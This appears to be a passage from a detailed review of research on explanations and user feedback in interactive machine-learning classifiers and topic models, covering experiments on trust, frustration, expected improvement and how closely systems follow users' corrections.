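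The explanation also has to make the shortcut recognisable. Snow is easy to recognise when the explanation shows little else. A heat map that highlights a blurred background shows which region the classifier used, but not whether the blur, the colour or the scenery mattered. For text, a list of words is more precise because it shows exactly which words the classifier used, but it cannot show cues such as the length of a message or the absence of a word.

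Previous knowledge makes a shortcut much easier to find because people can check for one they already suspect instead of searching for anything that might be wrong. The machine-learning students in the husky test had a general idea of what could go wrong, and two visible mistakes to help them. People in the uninformed group of the 2022 experiment had to decide for themselves what would count as suspicious. But telling people what to look for could also lead them to see a shortcut in a sound classifier. Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the classifier did not use.

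Noticing a shortcut is also easier than deciding what to do about it. The quality testers in the 2020 experiment had to weigh an odd heat map against predictions that may have looked fine. Striking out a word is a smaller decision than rejecting a whole classifier, so lay users who give word-level feedback may act on doubts that the testers put aside. The testers' ratings could therefore understate how well people can correct a text classifier.

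The remaining difficulty is shortcuts that look plausible. "Posting" looks out of place in an explanation, as does a hospital tag on an X-ray, but water behind a water bird looks like a good clue. Most of Lee and colleagues' participants still named the background, probably because they could see the mistakes it caused. The same display might expose "Reuters" if it showed people real articles that the classifier had called fake. But only about eight in every 1,000 real articles in the original data lack the name, so most of the useful examples would have to come from elsewhere.

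## Two experiments on frustration, trust and expected improvement

People who correct a classifier may like it more, because they can do something about its faults, or less, because they have looked at those faults closely. In *The Problem of Explanations without User Feedback*, Smith and Nolan (2018) were most concerned about people who see the faults and cannot respond. They suspected that such users might abandon a system, and proposed an experiment on how people react. Two years later, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues reported two experiments on the question in *No Explainability without Accountability*, with 180 crowdworkers in each.

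With a weak classifier, explanations made people like it less and the chance to give feedback made them like it more. With a strong classifier, the effects were smaller and depended on how explanations and feedback were combined. In both experiments, many people expected the classifier to improve, whether or not they had given it feedback.

### Sorting the boss's email

The participants imagined they had to sort their boss's emails about hockey and baseball, and judged whether a classifier would be worth using for the job. The emails were posts from two groups in the 20 Newsgroups dataset. In the first experiment, a naive Bayes classifier trained on 16 posts sorted 76.5% of 796 test posts correctly. In the second, one trained on 200 posts sorted 94.4% correctly. Of the 360 participants, 260 knew little or nothing about machine learning, and six said they knew a lot.

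The researchers assigned people at random to six groups of 30. Three groups saw each prediction with three words highlighted in the email as an explanation, and three saw only the prediction. In each set of three, one group gave no feedback, one gave label feedback and one gave word-level feedback. For word-level feedback, people named the three words they thought most useful for classifying the email and said which sport those words indicated. They could not strike words out.

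Everyone reviewed the same 20 emails. The weak classifier got five wrong and the strong one got two. All participants, including those in the groups without feedback, told the researchers which sport each email was about. More than 90% of these answers were right and 1% were wrong (the rest were "not sure"), so people could usually recognise the classifier's mistakes.

The classifier did not change during the session. The researchers reminded participants of this each time they gave feedback, and promised to update the classifier after the 20th email. They applied the feedback only after the study, but participants could not tell because they saw no more predictions. Keeping the classifier fixed separates the effect of giving feedback from the effect of using a better classifier. But because feedback always came with a promise of an update, participants who gave it had reason to think the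 classifier was about to improve, and their ratings may partly reflect that expectation.

The participants then rated statements on a seven-point scale. The one about frustration began "I would feel frustrated if I were to use this model", so the experiments measured how frustrating people thought the classifier would be to use, not how frustrating they found correcting it.

### Explanations of a weak classifier

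The table shows the share of each group who agreed, at least slightly, that the weak classifier would frustrate them, that they would trust it, and that they would use it. It covers 178 people because two did not complete the survey.

| Group | Frustrated | Would trust it | Would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, no feedback | 73% | 30% | 37% |
| Explanation, label feedback | 62% | 38% | 38% |
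| Explanation, word-level feedback | 48% | 45% | 48% |
| No explanation, no feedback | 50% | 57% | 50% |
| No explanation, label feedback | 27% | 73% | 77% |
| No explanation, word-level feedback | 23% | 77% | 77% |

Explanations increased frustration and reduced trust and willingness to use the classifier, and all three effects are very unlikely to be due to chance. Both kinds of feedback reduced frustration and increased trust compared with no feedback, but only word-level feedback significantly increased willingness to use the classifier. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni nevertheless call the evidence on feedback and trust inconclusive, because Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* that giving feedback lowered trust.

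Smith-Renner and colleagues report one result that doesn't fit the pattern, which is that word-level feedback lowered people's ratings of how well the weak classifier could tell the two sports apart. This finding is shaky because they state the opposite in their overview of the results, and slightly more people agreed that the classifier could tell the sports apart after word-level feedback (85%) than after none (80%). If the drop in ratings is real, it must have come from people agreeing less strongly.

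The researchers also asked people to give reasons for their frustration ratings. The most common reason, at 40%, was that the classifier was not good enough. People who had seen explanations gave this reason much more often. The reported split is 81% with explanations and 26% without, but this can't be exact, because two groups of equal size would then average more than 50%, not 40%. People without explanations tended to complain about the number of mistakes, while those with explanations often complained about the words, as in "I don't think it highlighted the best words in many cases".

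Some of these complaints were probably about the display rather than the classifier. For each email, the program highlighted the three words with the largest values of

$$|P(w\mid \text{baseball})-P(w\mid \text{hockey})|$$

Naive Bayes adds the logarithms of ratios, so this difference is only a rough guide to how much a word affects the classification. Suppose "game" has a probability of 0.020 in baseball posts and 0.014 in hockey posts, while "goalie" has 0.001 in baseball and 0.005 in hockey. The difference is 0.006 for "game" and 0.004 for "goalie", so "game" ranks higher. But "goalie" adds 1.6 to the score for hockey, while "game" adds about 0.4 to the score for baseball.

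The formula also does not take into account which sport a word supports. An email that contained both words would probably be classified as hockey, and the participant would see "game" highlighted even though it had counted towards baseball. Smith-Renner and colleagues acknowledge that the weak classifier's explanations were more likely to include words common in both classes, and that this could explain some of the frustration. A better display of the same classifier might have frustrated people less.

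### Whether it is worse to have no reply

Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected explanations to be frustrating because they would reveal faults that people could not fix. If so, explanations should increase frustration more among people who cannot give feedback than among people who can. Statisticians call this kind of pattern an interaction. A rough estimate of it, using the groups with no feedback and with word-level feedback, is

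$$(73-50)-(48-23)=-2$$

Explanations raised the share of frustrated people by 23 percentage points among those who gave no feedback, 25 points among those who gave word-level feedback, and 35 points among those who gave label feedback. The prediction requires the increase to be clearly larger without feedback than with it. The results for word-level feedback don't fit this, and those for label feedback fit it even less.

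The researchers' own test found no significant interaction for frustration, trust or willingness to use the classifier. The p-value of 0.094 they print for frustration is probably a mistake, because their F statistic of 0.06 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.94.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni are right that people who saw explanations and could give no feedback were the most frustrated. Seeing explanations and being unable to give feedback each added to frustration separately. Participants' comments suggest that the explanations were frustrating because the classifier was poor. Smith-Renner's dissertation, *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, summarises the result as frustration at explanations without a means for feedback, which makes it easy to assume instead that the explanations were frustrating because people could not respond to them.

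If the prediction had been right, designers could have removed much of the harm from explanations by adding a feedback button. In these results, feedback only offset the harm, since people with both explanations and word-level feedback were about as frustrated (48%) as people with neither (50%).

Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend that designers offer explanations and feedback together, although the weak classifier's ratings, taken alone, favor feedback without explanations. That classifier gets a quarter of its emails wrong, so designers should not necessarily want people to be content with it.

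### The same questions about a strong classifier

In the second experiment, average frustration fell from 3.9 to 2.6 on the seven-point scale, and neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected it.

| Group | Frustrated | Would trust it | Would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, no feedback | 23% | 73% | 80% |
| Explanation, label feedback | 27% | 77% | 73% |
| Explanation, word-level feedback | 10% | 83% | 90% |
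| No explanation, no feedback | 7% | 90% | 87% |
| No explanation, label feedback | 20% | 70% | 83% |
| No explanation, word-level feedback | 20% | 63% | 67% |

Trust did show a significant interaction this time, but only one difference between groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less (63%) than people who had neither the task nor an explanation (90%). Willingness to use the classifier showed a similar interaction, but no two groups differed significantly.

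In their discussion, Smith-Renner and colleagues instead say that asking for words without an explanation reduced trust compared with asking for words with one. The shares in the table, 63% and 83%, are consistent with this, but the difference was not significant. The experiment gives some reason to think that a request for words can reduce trust, and much less reason to think that an explanation would restore it.

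The researchers suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback when they can't see why the classifier needs it. Asking for help with a classifier that is nearly always right might also make people suspect a hidden fault. The same request had increased trust in the weak classifier, which clearly needed help.

Comparing the two experiments makes explanations look more useful. Among people who saw explanations, 38% trusted the weak classifier and 78% trusted the strong one. Among people who saw none, the figures were 69% and 74%, so their trust hardly depended on how good the classifier was. Nobody saw both classifiers, and the researchers did not test this comparison. But the contrast is large, and Ghai and colleagues found something similar with census records.

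The participants' comments fit this too. One person who saw the strong classifier's explanations wrote of its reasoning, "I agreed with it most of the time". This agreement shows that the words were plausible, but a classifier with plausible explanations can still rely on shortcuts. Explanations also made people feel that they understood the strong classifier better, though the effect was barely statistically significant and that feeling may be mistaken.

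### Expecting the classifier to learn by itself

People expect someone who can explain a mistake to learn from it. Smith-Renner and colleagues thought that explanations alone might likewise lead lay users to expect a classifier to improve. They asked people how well the classifier would do on new emails and how it would now label specific emails, including one it had got wrong earlier. The table gives the share who thought the weak classifier would now get that email right.

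| | No feedback | Label feedback | Word-level feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| Explanation | 43% | 86% | 73% |

People who give feedback can reasonably expect an improvement, especially after a promise that it will be used, but 53% of the 60 people who had given none also thought the classifier would correct its mistake. Explanations did not cause this expectation, since fewer people in the groups without feedback expected a correction if they had seen explanations. With 30 people in each group, though, this difference could be chance.

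The 53% may be somewhat too high as a measure of false expectations, because there were only two possible answers and anyone who had forgotten the earlier mistake would naturally have chosen the email's real topic. But the more general question gave a similar result. Forty-seven percent of the people who had given no feedback expected the weak classifier to do better on new emails, compared with 59% after label feedback and 76% after word-level feedback.

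The reasons people gave suggest that many misunderstood how classifiers work. Among the 60 participants without feedback, 17 said the classifier would learn from its mistakes or expressed a similar misconception. One wrote that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms". Only 13% of the 60 correctly answered that the classifier had nothing to learn from. In the second experiment, 19% of all participants, including one who explained that "the machine gains consciousness", expected the classifier to teach itself.

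The procedure may have encouraged some of this. Even the people without feedback had told the researchers the right topic of all 20 emails. The instructions said that these answers were for the researchers, but a person could easily assume that the classifier would also learn from them. In ordinary use, people might form the same belief whenever they move a message to another folder.

Word-level feedback raised people's expectations of improvement in both experiments. With the strong classifier, people who had given word-level feedback expected significantly more improvement than people who had given label feedback or none. Some people who gave label feedback doubted that it was enough. One objected that "simply telling it that it was wrong may make it less accurate", because the feedback would not explain how the classifier had made the mistake.

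Smith-Renner and colleagues advise designers to tell people what will happen to their feedback and how accurate the classifier could become. If a system does not use feedback, designers should make clear that it will not learn from anything people do. Updates can disappoint people, but Honeycutt and colleagues found that a text classifier can also seem to improve when it has not changed. The later studies in Smith-Renner's dissertation deal with people who do see updates, in programs that group texts by topic.

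### What the feedback was worth

After each experiment, the researchers applied every person's feedback to a fresh copy of the classifier and tested the result on the 796 test posts.

| Average accuracy | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After one person's label feedback | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| After one person's word-level feedback | 86.2% | 95.8% |

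Word-level feedback reduced the weak classifier's errors from about 187 posts to 110, and the strong classifier's from about 45 to 33. The second gain is only 1.4 percentage points, but it removed about a quarter of the strong classifier's errors. Label feedback left about 131 errors in the weak classifier and 39 in the strong one. These results agree with Wu and colleagues' simulations, in which people's choices of words helped most when there was little training data.

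To apply label feedback, the researchers added the 20 emails to the training data with the person's labels. This more than doubled the weak classifier's 16 examples but increased the strong one's only from 200 to 220. For word-level feedback, they raised a word's weight for the named sport by 20% and cut its weight for the other sport by 20%.

If the weights are the word's probabilities in the two classes, this multiplies the ratio between them by 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. Suppose "pitcher" has a probability of 0.004 in baseball posts and 0.002 in hockey posts. The update changes these to 0.0048 and 0.0016, so the ratio rises from 2 to 3, and the word's contribution to the score for baseball rises from about 0.7 to 1.1.

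The researchers don't say whether they adjusted a word again each time the same person named it. If they did, naming a word for five emails would multiply its ratio by about 7.6. An adjustment other than 20% could also have changed how word-level feedback compared with label feedback. The result for label feedback has limited generality because everyone labelled the same 20 emails, nearly always correctly, so it is close to a test of one particular set of extra training examples.

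Seeing explanations made almost no difference to the resulting accuracy, which differed by less than 0.2 percentage points in both experiments and for both kinds of feedback. This could not be seen in the EluciDebug experiment, because everyone who gave word-level feedback there also saw explanations. Here, people gave equally useful words without explanations, presumably because they already knew which words belong to hockey and which to baseball.

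Explanations had some influence on which words people chose. In the first experiment, 28% of the words chosen by people who saw explanations were among the classifier's top three for the email, compared with 21% for people who did not see them. In the second, the figures were 52% and 40%. The difference may be due to anchoring. It amounts to about one extra shared word in every five emails with the weak classifier and one in every three with the strong one.

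In the first experiment, 76.9% of the 3,533 words that people chose were outside the weak classifier's top three. In the second, 54% of 3,589 words were outside the strong classifier's top three, so people evidently found its words more sensible. But the 76.9% may overstate how many of the weak classifier's words people rejected, because they could choose only three words per email. Someone who picked "goalie" instead of "team" may have had no objection to "team".

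### Higher accuracy with the shortcuts still there

The accuracy gains show that lay users can supply useful words, but not that anyone removed a shortcut, because the test posts came from the same two newsgroups as the training posts.

The researchers had deleted the "From:" lines so that the classifier would not learn email addresses, but this probably left many other clues. In scikit-learn's examples from four other newsgroups, the clues that identify a group include the header "Distribution:" and the word "article", which introduces quotations from earlier messages. In another scikit-learn example, "caltech" is one of the words that most strongly indicate the atheism group, because the university's name appears in the addresses of people whom others quote. Deleting the sender's own address would not remove it.

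The participants had little chance to notice these clues because the researchers had chosen emails of 30 to 120 characters for the session, which left hardly any room for headers and signatures. Even someone who spotted a clue could not tell the classifier to ignore it, because word-level feedback meant naming good words, and the update strengthened only those words.

Giving more weight to relevant words can hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose "distribution" adds 1.5 to the score for hockey, and "pitcher" and "inning" each add 0.7 to the score for baseball. The classifier then labels a baseball post with all three words as hockey, by 1.5 to 1.4. After a participant names the two baseball words, each adds 1.1, and the classifier correctly labels the post as baseball, by 2.2 to 1.5. This counts as an improvement in the test, but "distribution" still adds 1.5 to the score for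 hockey. The classifier would still label a news report about a pitcher and the distribution of tickets as hockey, by 1.5 to 1.1.

Label feedback could even strengthen a shortcut, since the extra training emails came from the same newsgroups and might contain it too. An out-of-distribution test or a planted shortcut would have shown more clearly whether either kind of feedback made the classifier rely less on shortcuts.

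## What happens when a correction seems to be ignored

The people in those two experiments never saw an updated classifier. Someone who does may find that it repeats the mistake they just corrected, even if the correction was right and the program fully applied it.

### Why a good correction may change nothing

Take an email about baseball that a naive Bayes classifier has labelled as hockey. Its log-odds for baseball are −1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 18%:

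$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5}}\approx 0.18$$

The user names "pitcher" as a baseball word. If the program uses the 20% rule from Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiments, the correction adds log(1.2/0.8), or about 0.41, to the log-odds. The probability of baseball rises to only 25%, so the email keeps the wrong label.

| Baseball words the user has named | Log-odds for baseball | Probability of baseball | Label |
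|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.50 | 18% | Hockey |
| One | −1.09 | 25% | Hockey |
| Two | −0.69 | 33% | Hockey |
| Three | −0.28 | 43% | Hockey |
| Four | +0.12 | 53% | Baseball |

A user who sees only the label would think the first three corrections had failed. Participants in the two experiments could name only three words per email, so they could not have corrected this email's label unless one of those words occurred more than once.

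A larger adjustment, such as raising and cutting the word's probabilities by 64%, would change the label after a single correction. But it would also add 1.5 to the log-odds of every other email that contains "pitcher". A hockey email about a pitcher of beer, correctly labelled at −1.2, would then be labelled baseball. Under the 20% rule, it would move only to about −0.8 and keep its label.

A correction can also seem to be ignored when words occur together, as "Posting" and "Host" do. Logistic regression fits all the weights jointly, so it can cancel a correction almost completely. For example, it might give a weight of 1 to each of two words that always appear together. If the user deletes one and the program retrains, the weight of the other rises to nearly 2, and the predictions hardly change.

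Old training data can also outweigh a user's correction. Suppose "meeting" occurs in 300 of 1,000 personal messages and 100 of 1,000 work messages, so it counts towards Personal. A user who moves one message with this word to the work folder raises the work figure to 101 of 1,001. They would have to move 286 such messages before the word stopped counting towards Personal. With ten messages in each folder and the same proportions, three would be enough.

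### Students who found that the program learned too little

In *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008) gave 43 students without a computer science background 40 minutes to file 50 Enron emails. The program started with ten sorted messages in each of five folders. Students could correct a message's predicted folder, add or remove keywords, and raise a keyword's weight. The program then revised its predictions and marked in red every message whose predicted folder had changed.

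Afterwards, 16 students complained that the program had learned too little. One wrote that "what I did frequently seemed to have little effect". But another 12 complained that a small change could send most of the inbox to one folder, an effect the researchers call the "wall of red".

The update method, user co-training, helps explain the first complaint. With this method, a new keyword makes no difference unless it changes which ten messages the program adds to the training data or where it files them. Giving a word the maximum weight twice also had the same effect as doing so once.

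The second complaint had to do with the small amount of training data. The researchers trained one participant's classifier on gradually more messages, using the original owners' folders as labels. After 50 messages, it sorted many emails from the Systems folder correctly, but after 51 it got almost none of them right. Every participant's classifier went through a similar unstable period.

Students who rated the program as more frustrating were more likely to complain about how it learned. But this analysis combined complaints about too little learning with complaints about too much, so it does not show that students were frustrated by being unable to see an effect in particular. Honeycutt and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people can become frustrated when they cannot see how their feedback has changed a model, but that claim is narrower than what the researchers tested.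 Average frustration was only around the middle of a five-point scale.

The students' effort did not reliably make the classifier more accurate, either. Computer faults destroyed the records of 13 participants. For 60% of the other 30, using the keywords as well as the labels gave a more accurate classifier than using the labels alone, but this split could easily be due to chance. The change in accuracy ranged from a 47% fall to a 45% rise.

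### Measuring how closely a program follows corrections

Two later studies measured this directly, but with topic models instead of classifiers. A topic model groups documents without using labels. It finds words that tend to occur in the same documents and presents each topic as a ranked list of words. Someone who adds a word to a topic can check whether it appears in the list. The effect of correcting a classifier is usually harder to see, so the results may not carry over.

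Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2019), in *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?*, proposed a score that the later study calls adherence. For a request to move a word, it is

$$\text{adherence}=\frac{\text{actual change in rank}}{\text{requested change in rank}}$$

A score of 1 means the word went exactly where the user wanted, and 0 means it did not move. If a user moves a word up two places and it ends up one place lower than it started, the score is −0.5.

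The researchers compared three systems. Two used informed priors, which work like EluciDebug's imaginary occurrences of a word. The third used constraints, which push the word's real occurrences in the documents towards the chosen topic. In one test, a user wanted to add "injustice" to a topic about law, where it ranked 1,035th. Informed priors moved it to first place, but constraints moved it only to 631st because the word was too rare in the documents.

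The researchers simulated two users rather than recruiting people. The "good" user knew the true categories of 7,000 news articles and tried to make mixed topics more focused. The "random" user made arbitrary requests. The researchers ran each combination of system, user and type of request 100 times. For a new topic, the score is the share of the user's chosen words that appear in it.

| Request from the "good" user | Constraints | Informed priors (two systems) |
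|---|---|---|
| Remove a word | 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Add a word | 0.86 | 0.98 and 0.98 |
| Create a topic from chosen words | 0.81 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Change the order of words | 0.19 | 0.56 and 0.44 |

Informed priors followed most requests more closely, but constraints generally produced more coherent topics, meaning topics whose top words tend to appear together in other texts.

### What people noticed

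In *Digging into User Control*, Smith-Renner, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested the same three approaches with 100 crowdworkers and analysed data from 95 of them. Most had little or no experience with machine learning. Each worker used one system for 20 to 45 minutes to organise about 9,000 tweets complaining about airlines into topics for an imaginary travel blog.

The researchers also measured instability, which is how much an update changes the topics the user did not edit. For each of these topics, they compared the top 20 words before and after the update. If three of the 20 disappeared, the instability for that topic was 0.15. Smith-Renner's dissertation, *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, traces both adherence and instability to an earlier user study.

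| Average | Constraints | Priors, faster updates | Priors, slower updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured adherence | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| "The tool made the changes I asked it to make" (1–7) | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Measured instability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Perceived unexpected changes (1–7) | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Seconds per update | 19.3 | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Frustration (1–7) | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

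All the measured differences were statistically significant, but of the ratings in the table, only the one about requested changes differed significantly between the systems. People noticed low adherence mainly where it was easy to check. When users of the constraint system reordered words, adherence was only 0.06, and they rated that operation far lower than users of the other systems did. One participant using informed priors complained that reordering had failed "even though I tried it three times". But when users of the constraint system created a new topic, the system included only about half of their words, and they still rated the operation as highly as users of the other systems did.

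Lack of control was the most common surprise, mentioned by 35 participants, and 21 said they disliked it. Twice as many (42) disliked the slow updates. Slowness may explain why the system with informed priors, which was slower but followed requests more closely, was about as frustrating as the one with constraints. The differences in frustration and trust were not statistically significant.

Two people said they liked the instability and two said they disliked it. One was pleased that the word list updated by itself, while another objected when a word they had removed appeared in a different topic.

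People who used the constraint system also spent less time on the task, an average of 31 minutes compared with 33 and 35. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that these people may have given up because the system seemed to ignore their corrections. The difference was barely significant, and the researchers did not ask people why they stopped. Even this system mostly applied people's corrections, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people react when nearly all their corrections fail.

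### Ignored advice in human teams

Research on human teams offers an analogy. *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams* (Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza, 1995) reports an experiment with existing management teams. Whether members' input was considered, and how much it influenced the decision, affected how fair they thought the procedure was, which in turn affected their commitment to the decision and their trust in the leader. Honeycutt and colleagues cite this experiment and a 1996 study by Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke as evidence that giving input lowers trust if it is then ignored.

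A designer deciding whether to ask for corrections needs to know whether being ignored is worse than never being asked. Korsgaard and colleagues' main finding, that consideration and influence matter, does not answer this. Team leaders also differ from classifiers because they can choose to disregard advice, and people may resent that choice. A classifier that stays at 25% has made no such choice, but a user who sees only an unchanged label may not realize this.

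### Remedies that people have tried

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep people from feeling ignored. Participants have used some of these in experiments, but none of those experiments compared the same program with and without one particular remedy to see whether people felt less ignored.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend updating the predictions, explanations and performance figures immediately after every adjustment. The 2008 email program updated its predictions immediately, and the red markings made its overreactions obvious. But markings that appear only when a label changes don't help a user whose correction has moved the probability of a label from 18% to 25%, so the program would have to show the probabilities as well.

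Students in the 2008 experiment undid only 1.32% of their keyword changes, or one or two per person, and were more likely to undo a change that had moved many messages to the wrong folders. In the topic-model experiment, 36 of the 95 participants used undo, for about 2% of all changes. They most often reversed topic deletions, which every system had carried out perfectly, so they were probably experimenting. Undo is useful when a correction has gone too far, but it does not help people whose correction seems to have had no effect.

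Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also suggest letting people check and revise their feedback before the program applies it. The 2008 program had an "Apply" button, and students revised 9% of their keyword changes and 75% of their folder choices before pressing it, but they could not see the effects in advance. The "logic" version of the 2010 transcript program came closer to a preview because it showed how many segments a word could affect. But it also added the sentences about absent words, so it did not test previews alone.

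A system can tell people what happened to their feedback. Each time a student filed a message in the 2008 program, a panel described the possible benefits and risks of the student's changes. Eight of the 43 students mentioned the panel afterwards, and they understood it as a measure of their progress. In their topic-model paper, Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend explaining why a system could not follow a request, but they did not test this. For the email at 25%, the explanation might be that "pitcher" now counts more towards baseball but other words still outweigh it.

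They also recommend letting users lock parts of a model they are satisfied with, but again did not test this. They suggest "superficial adherence" as well, in which the program changes the displayed word list as requested but leaves the underlying model alone. This might please someone organising tweets, but it would defeat the purpose of debugging a classifier. A user who struck out "Posting" would see it disappear from the explanation while the classifier kept using it.

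### When following the user does harm

A program that follows every correction will also follow the bad ones. Kumar and colleagues question whether users should have control when their wishes conflict with the data. *Evaluating Interactive Topic Models in Applied Settings* (Gao, Norkute and Agrawal, 2024) reports that people's changes sometimes made topic models easier to interpret and better at prediction, but could also fit them too closely to the training data.

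People may not notice when their feedback harms the model. In the experiment with tweets, 98% of participants thought they had improved their model, but only 42% had raised its coherence score. The researchers suspect that the score doesn't measure everything people care about, so the real success rate may have been higher than 42%.

In simulations, a less compliant system can offer some protection against bad corrections. When the random user tried to create topics from unrelated words, the constraint system included only 8% of the words, compared with 81% of the good user's. The systems with informed priors accepted nearly everything from both users. But the constraint system followed the random user's requests to add a word almost as closely as the good user's (0.82 and 0.86), and it followed the random user's requests to reorder words more closely (0.41 and 0.19).

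Debugging a classifier is also difficult because the fault is often in the training data. A program that accepts a correction only when those data support it will keep the shortcuts that the user is trying to remove. In the newsgroup posts, "Posting" strongly predicts the atheism label, so the program would reject a sensible request to ignore the word. It would also reject a request to remove "problems" from the product review classifier, this time correctly. The training data alone cannot show which request is mistaken. The program could instead apply each correction to a copy of the classifier and test the copy on labelled texts from another source, which would give it a better basis for accepting or rejecting the correction.

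## Experiments on whether giving feedback lowers trust

Smith-Renner and colleagues found that people trusted a weak email classifier more after giving it feedback. But in 2020, Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who corrected the mistakes of a program that detected faces in photographs trusted it less than people who only pointed them out. In July 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues reported three experiments, two of them with a text classifier, in which feedback had no detectable effect on trust. They think that correcting a system lowers trust only when each correction has a single right answer. The experiments don't establish this, partly because the face detector and the text classifier differed in several other ways.

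### Correcting a face detector

In the 2020 experiment, 153 crowdworkers reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. They believed that an AI system had drawn a box around each face, but the researchers had placed the boxes by hand. In 18 of the photographs, the researchers had left a face without a box or put a box around something other than a face.

Seventy-eight people corrected these mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. The other 75 people only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

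In each group, the system's accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the last for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust the system more if it improved after their corrections, and less if it did not. But the people who corrected boxes trusted it less and thought it less accurate whichever way its accuracy moved. They had noticed the changes, since people who saw accuracy rise described the change much more favourably than people who saw it fall.

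To measure trust, the researchers averaged people's agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. The statements were that the system performs reliably, that its output is as good as a highly competent person's, and that it is easy to follow what it does. Correcting boxes accounted for 4.9% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in estimated accuracy. For two groups of about equal size, a share of variation *η²* corresponds to a difference of *d* standard deviations between the averages:

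$$d=2\sqrt{\frac{\eta^2}{1-\eta^2}}=2\sqrt{\frac{0.049}{0.951}}\approx 0.45$$

If trust ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 63% chance that a randomly chosen person who corrected boxes would report less trust than a randomly chosen person who did not. If correcting boxes had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

The researchers suggest that people remember errors better when they have repaired them. A photograph with the right boxes needed no repair, so people could move on quickly, while a wrong one took time and effort. Suppose a repaired error weighs *k* times as much in someone's memory as a correct result. After a round with 24 correct photographs and six wrong ones, the accuracy they remember is

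$$\frac{24}{24+6k}$$

This is 80% if *k* is 1 and 73% if *k* is 1.5. The weights are invented, and the researchers did not test what people remembered.

They also mention the simpler explanation that people found the corrections a nuisance. There is some evidence that detailed feedback is tiring. The University of Florida's *Keeping humans in the loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which people checked AI-written descriptions of short video clips. Models learned more when people corrected the text or commented in their own words than when they gave simpler feedback, but giving the richer feedback tired people, and they performed worse over time. The University of Florida reports nothing about trust, so the idea that tired people blame the system is still a guess.

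Something other than the correcting may have been the cause. The people who corrected boxes were also the only ones who believed that the system was learning from them, and the only ones who had to wait for it.

### Correcting a system without believing that it learns

In a 2026 experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues separated the effect of correcting the system from the effect of believing that it updates. They used the same face detector but kept its accuracy at 80% throughout. They compared four groups, totalling 107 crowdworkers. Two groups corrected the detector's boxes, and two only marked whether the detector was right or wrong on each photograph. In each pair, one group believed that the system updated between rounds, and the other believed that its answers would only go to the researchers.

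Believing in the updates made no significant difference to any measure, but people did not believe in them very firmly. On average, those who had heard about the updates agreed only slightly (4.7 out of 7) that the system used their feedback correctly.

The effects of correcting boxes were different from those in 2020.

| Measure | Effect of correcting boxes in 2020 | Effect of correcting boxes in 2026 |
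|---|---|---|
| Trust | Lower | Not significant |
| Estimated accuracy | Lower | Not significant |
| Perceived change in accuracy | Not significant | More negative |

The result for estimated accuracy in 2026 was close to significant. The researchers report a p-value of 0.050, but their F statistic corresponds to about 0.057. The result for perceived change was barely significant, with a p-value of about 0.0495, and would not have been significant after a correction for testing three measures.

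In their abstract, Honeycutt and colleagues nevertheless state that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy in the task with objective answers, "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved". This accurately describes the 2020 experiment, but in the 2026 experiment accuracy never changed, and the researchers' own tests found neither effect. In their introduction, they also present both effects as findings of the new experiment, but in their summary of its results they mention only the perceived change.

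The 2026 results don't refute the earlier ones either. If correcting boxes lowers trust by 0.45 standard deviations, an experiment with 107 people would detect the effect only about 64% of the time.

The two experiments are also not independent, because two of the four groups in the 2026 experiment consist of people from the 2020 experiment. One of these groups corrected boxes and believed the system was updating, and the other did neither. It is therefore impossible to tell whether correcting lowers trust only among people who think the system is learning. The test would compare these two groups combined against the other two combined, so any difference could also come from differences between the people from 2020 and those recruited later.

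All four groups thought the system had become slightly less accurate by the third round, although it had not.

### Editing the words behind a classification

For the text experiments, the researchers trained a naive Bayes classifier to label textbook passages as history or computer science. In one experiment, 144 crowdworkers read 45 passages in three rounds of 15. With each passage, they saw the predicted subject and the five words that contributed most to the prediction. The classifier was right 80% of the time in every round.

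There were three groups:

- The first group believed that they were checking the classifier's quality for the researchers, and gave it no feedback.
- The label-feedback group corrected the predicted subject when it was wrong.
- The word-level group also edited the list of five words. They could click on words in the passage to change the list, and put the most important ones at the top.

All participants rated the relevance of the classifier's words. The two groups that gave feedback waited 45 seconds between rounds for an update that never took place.

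The researchers repeated the experiment with 94 computing students, who are not lay users in the same sense. Feedback made no significant difference in either experiment.

| p-value for differences between the three groups | Crowdworkers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Estimated accuracy | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Rated relevance of the words | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The trust result for the students has a small flaw. Its degrees of freedom fit 104 people rather than 94, so the researchers seem to have included the ten students they had excluded for misjudging too many passages.

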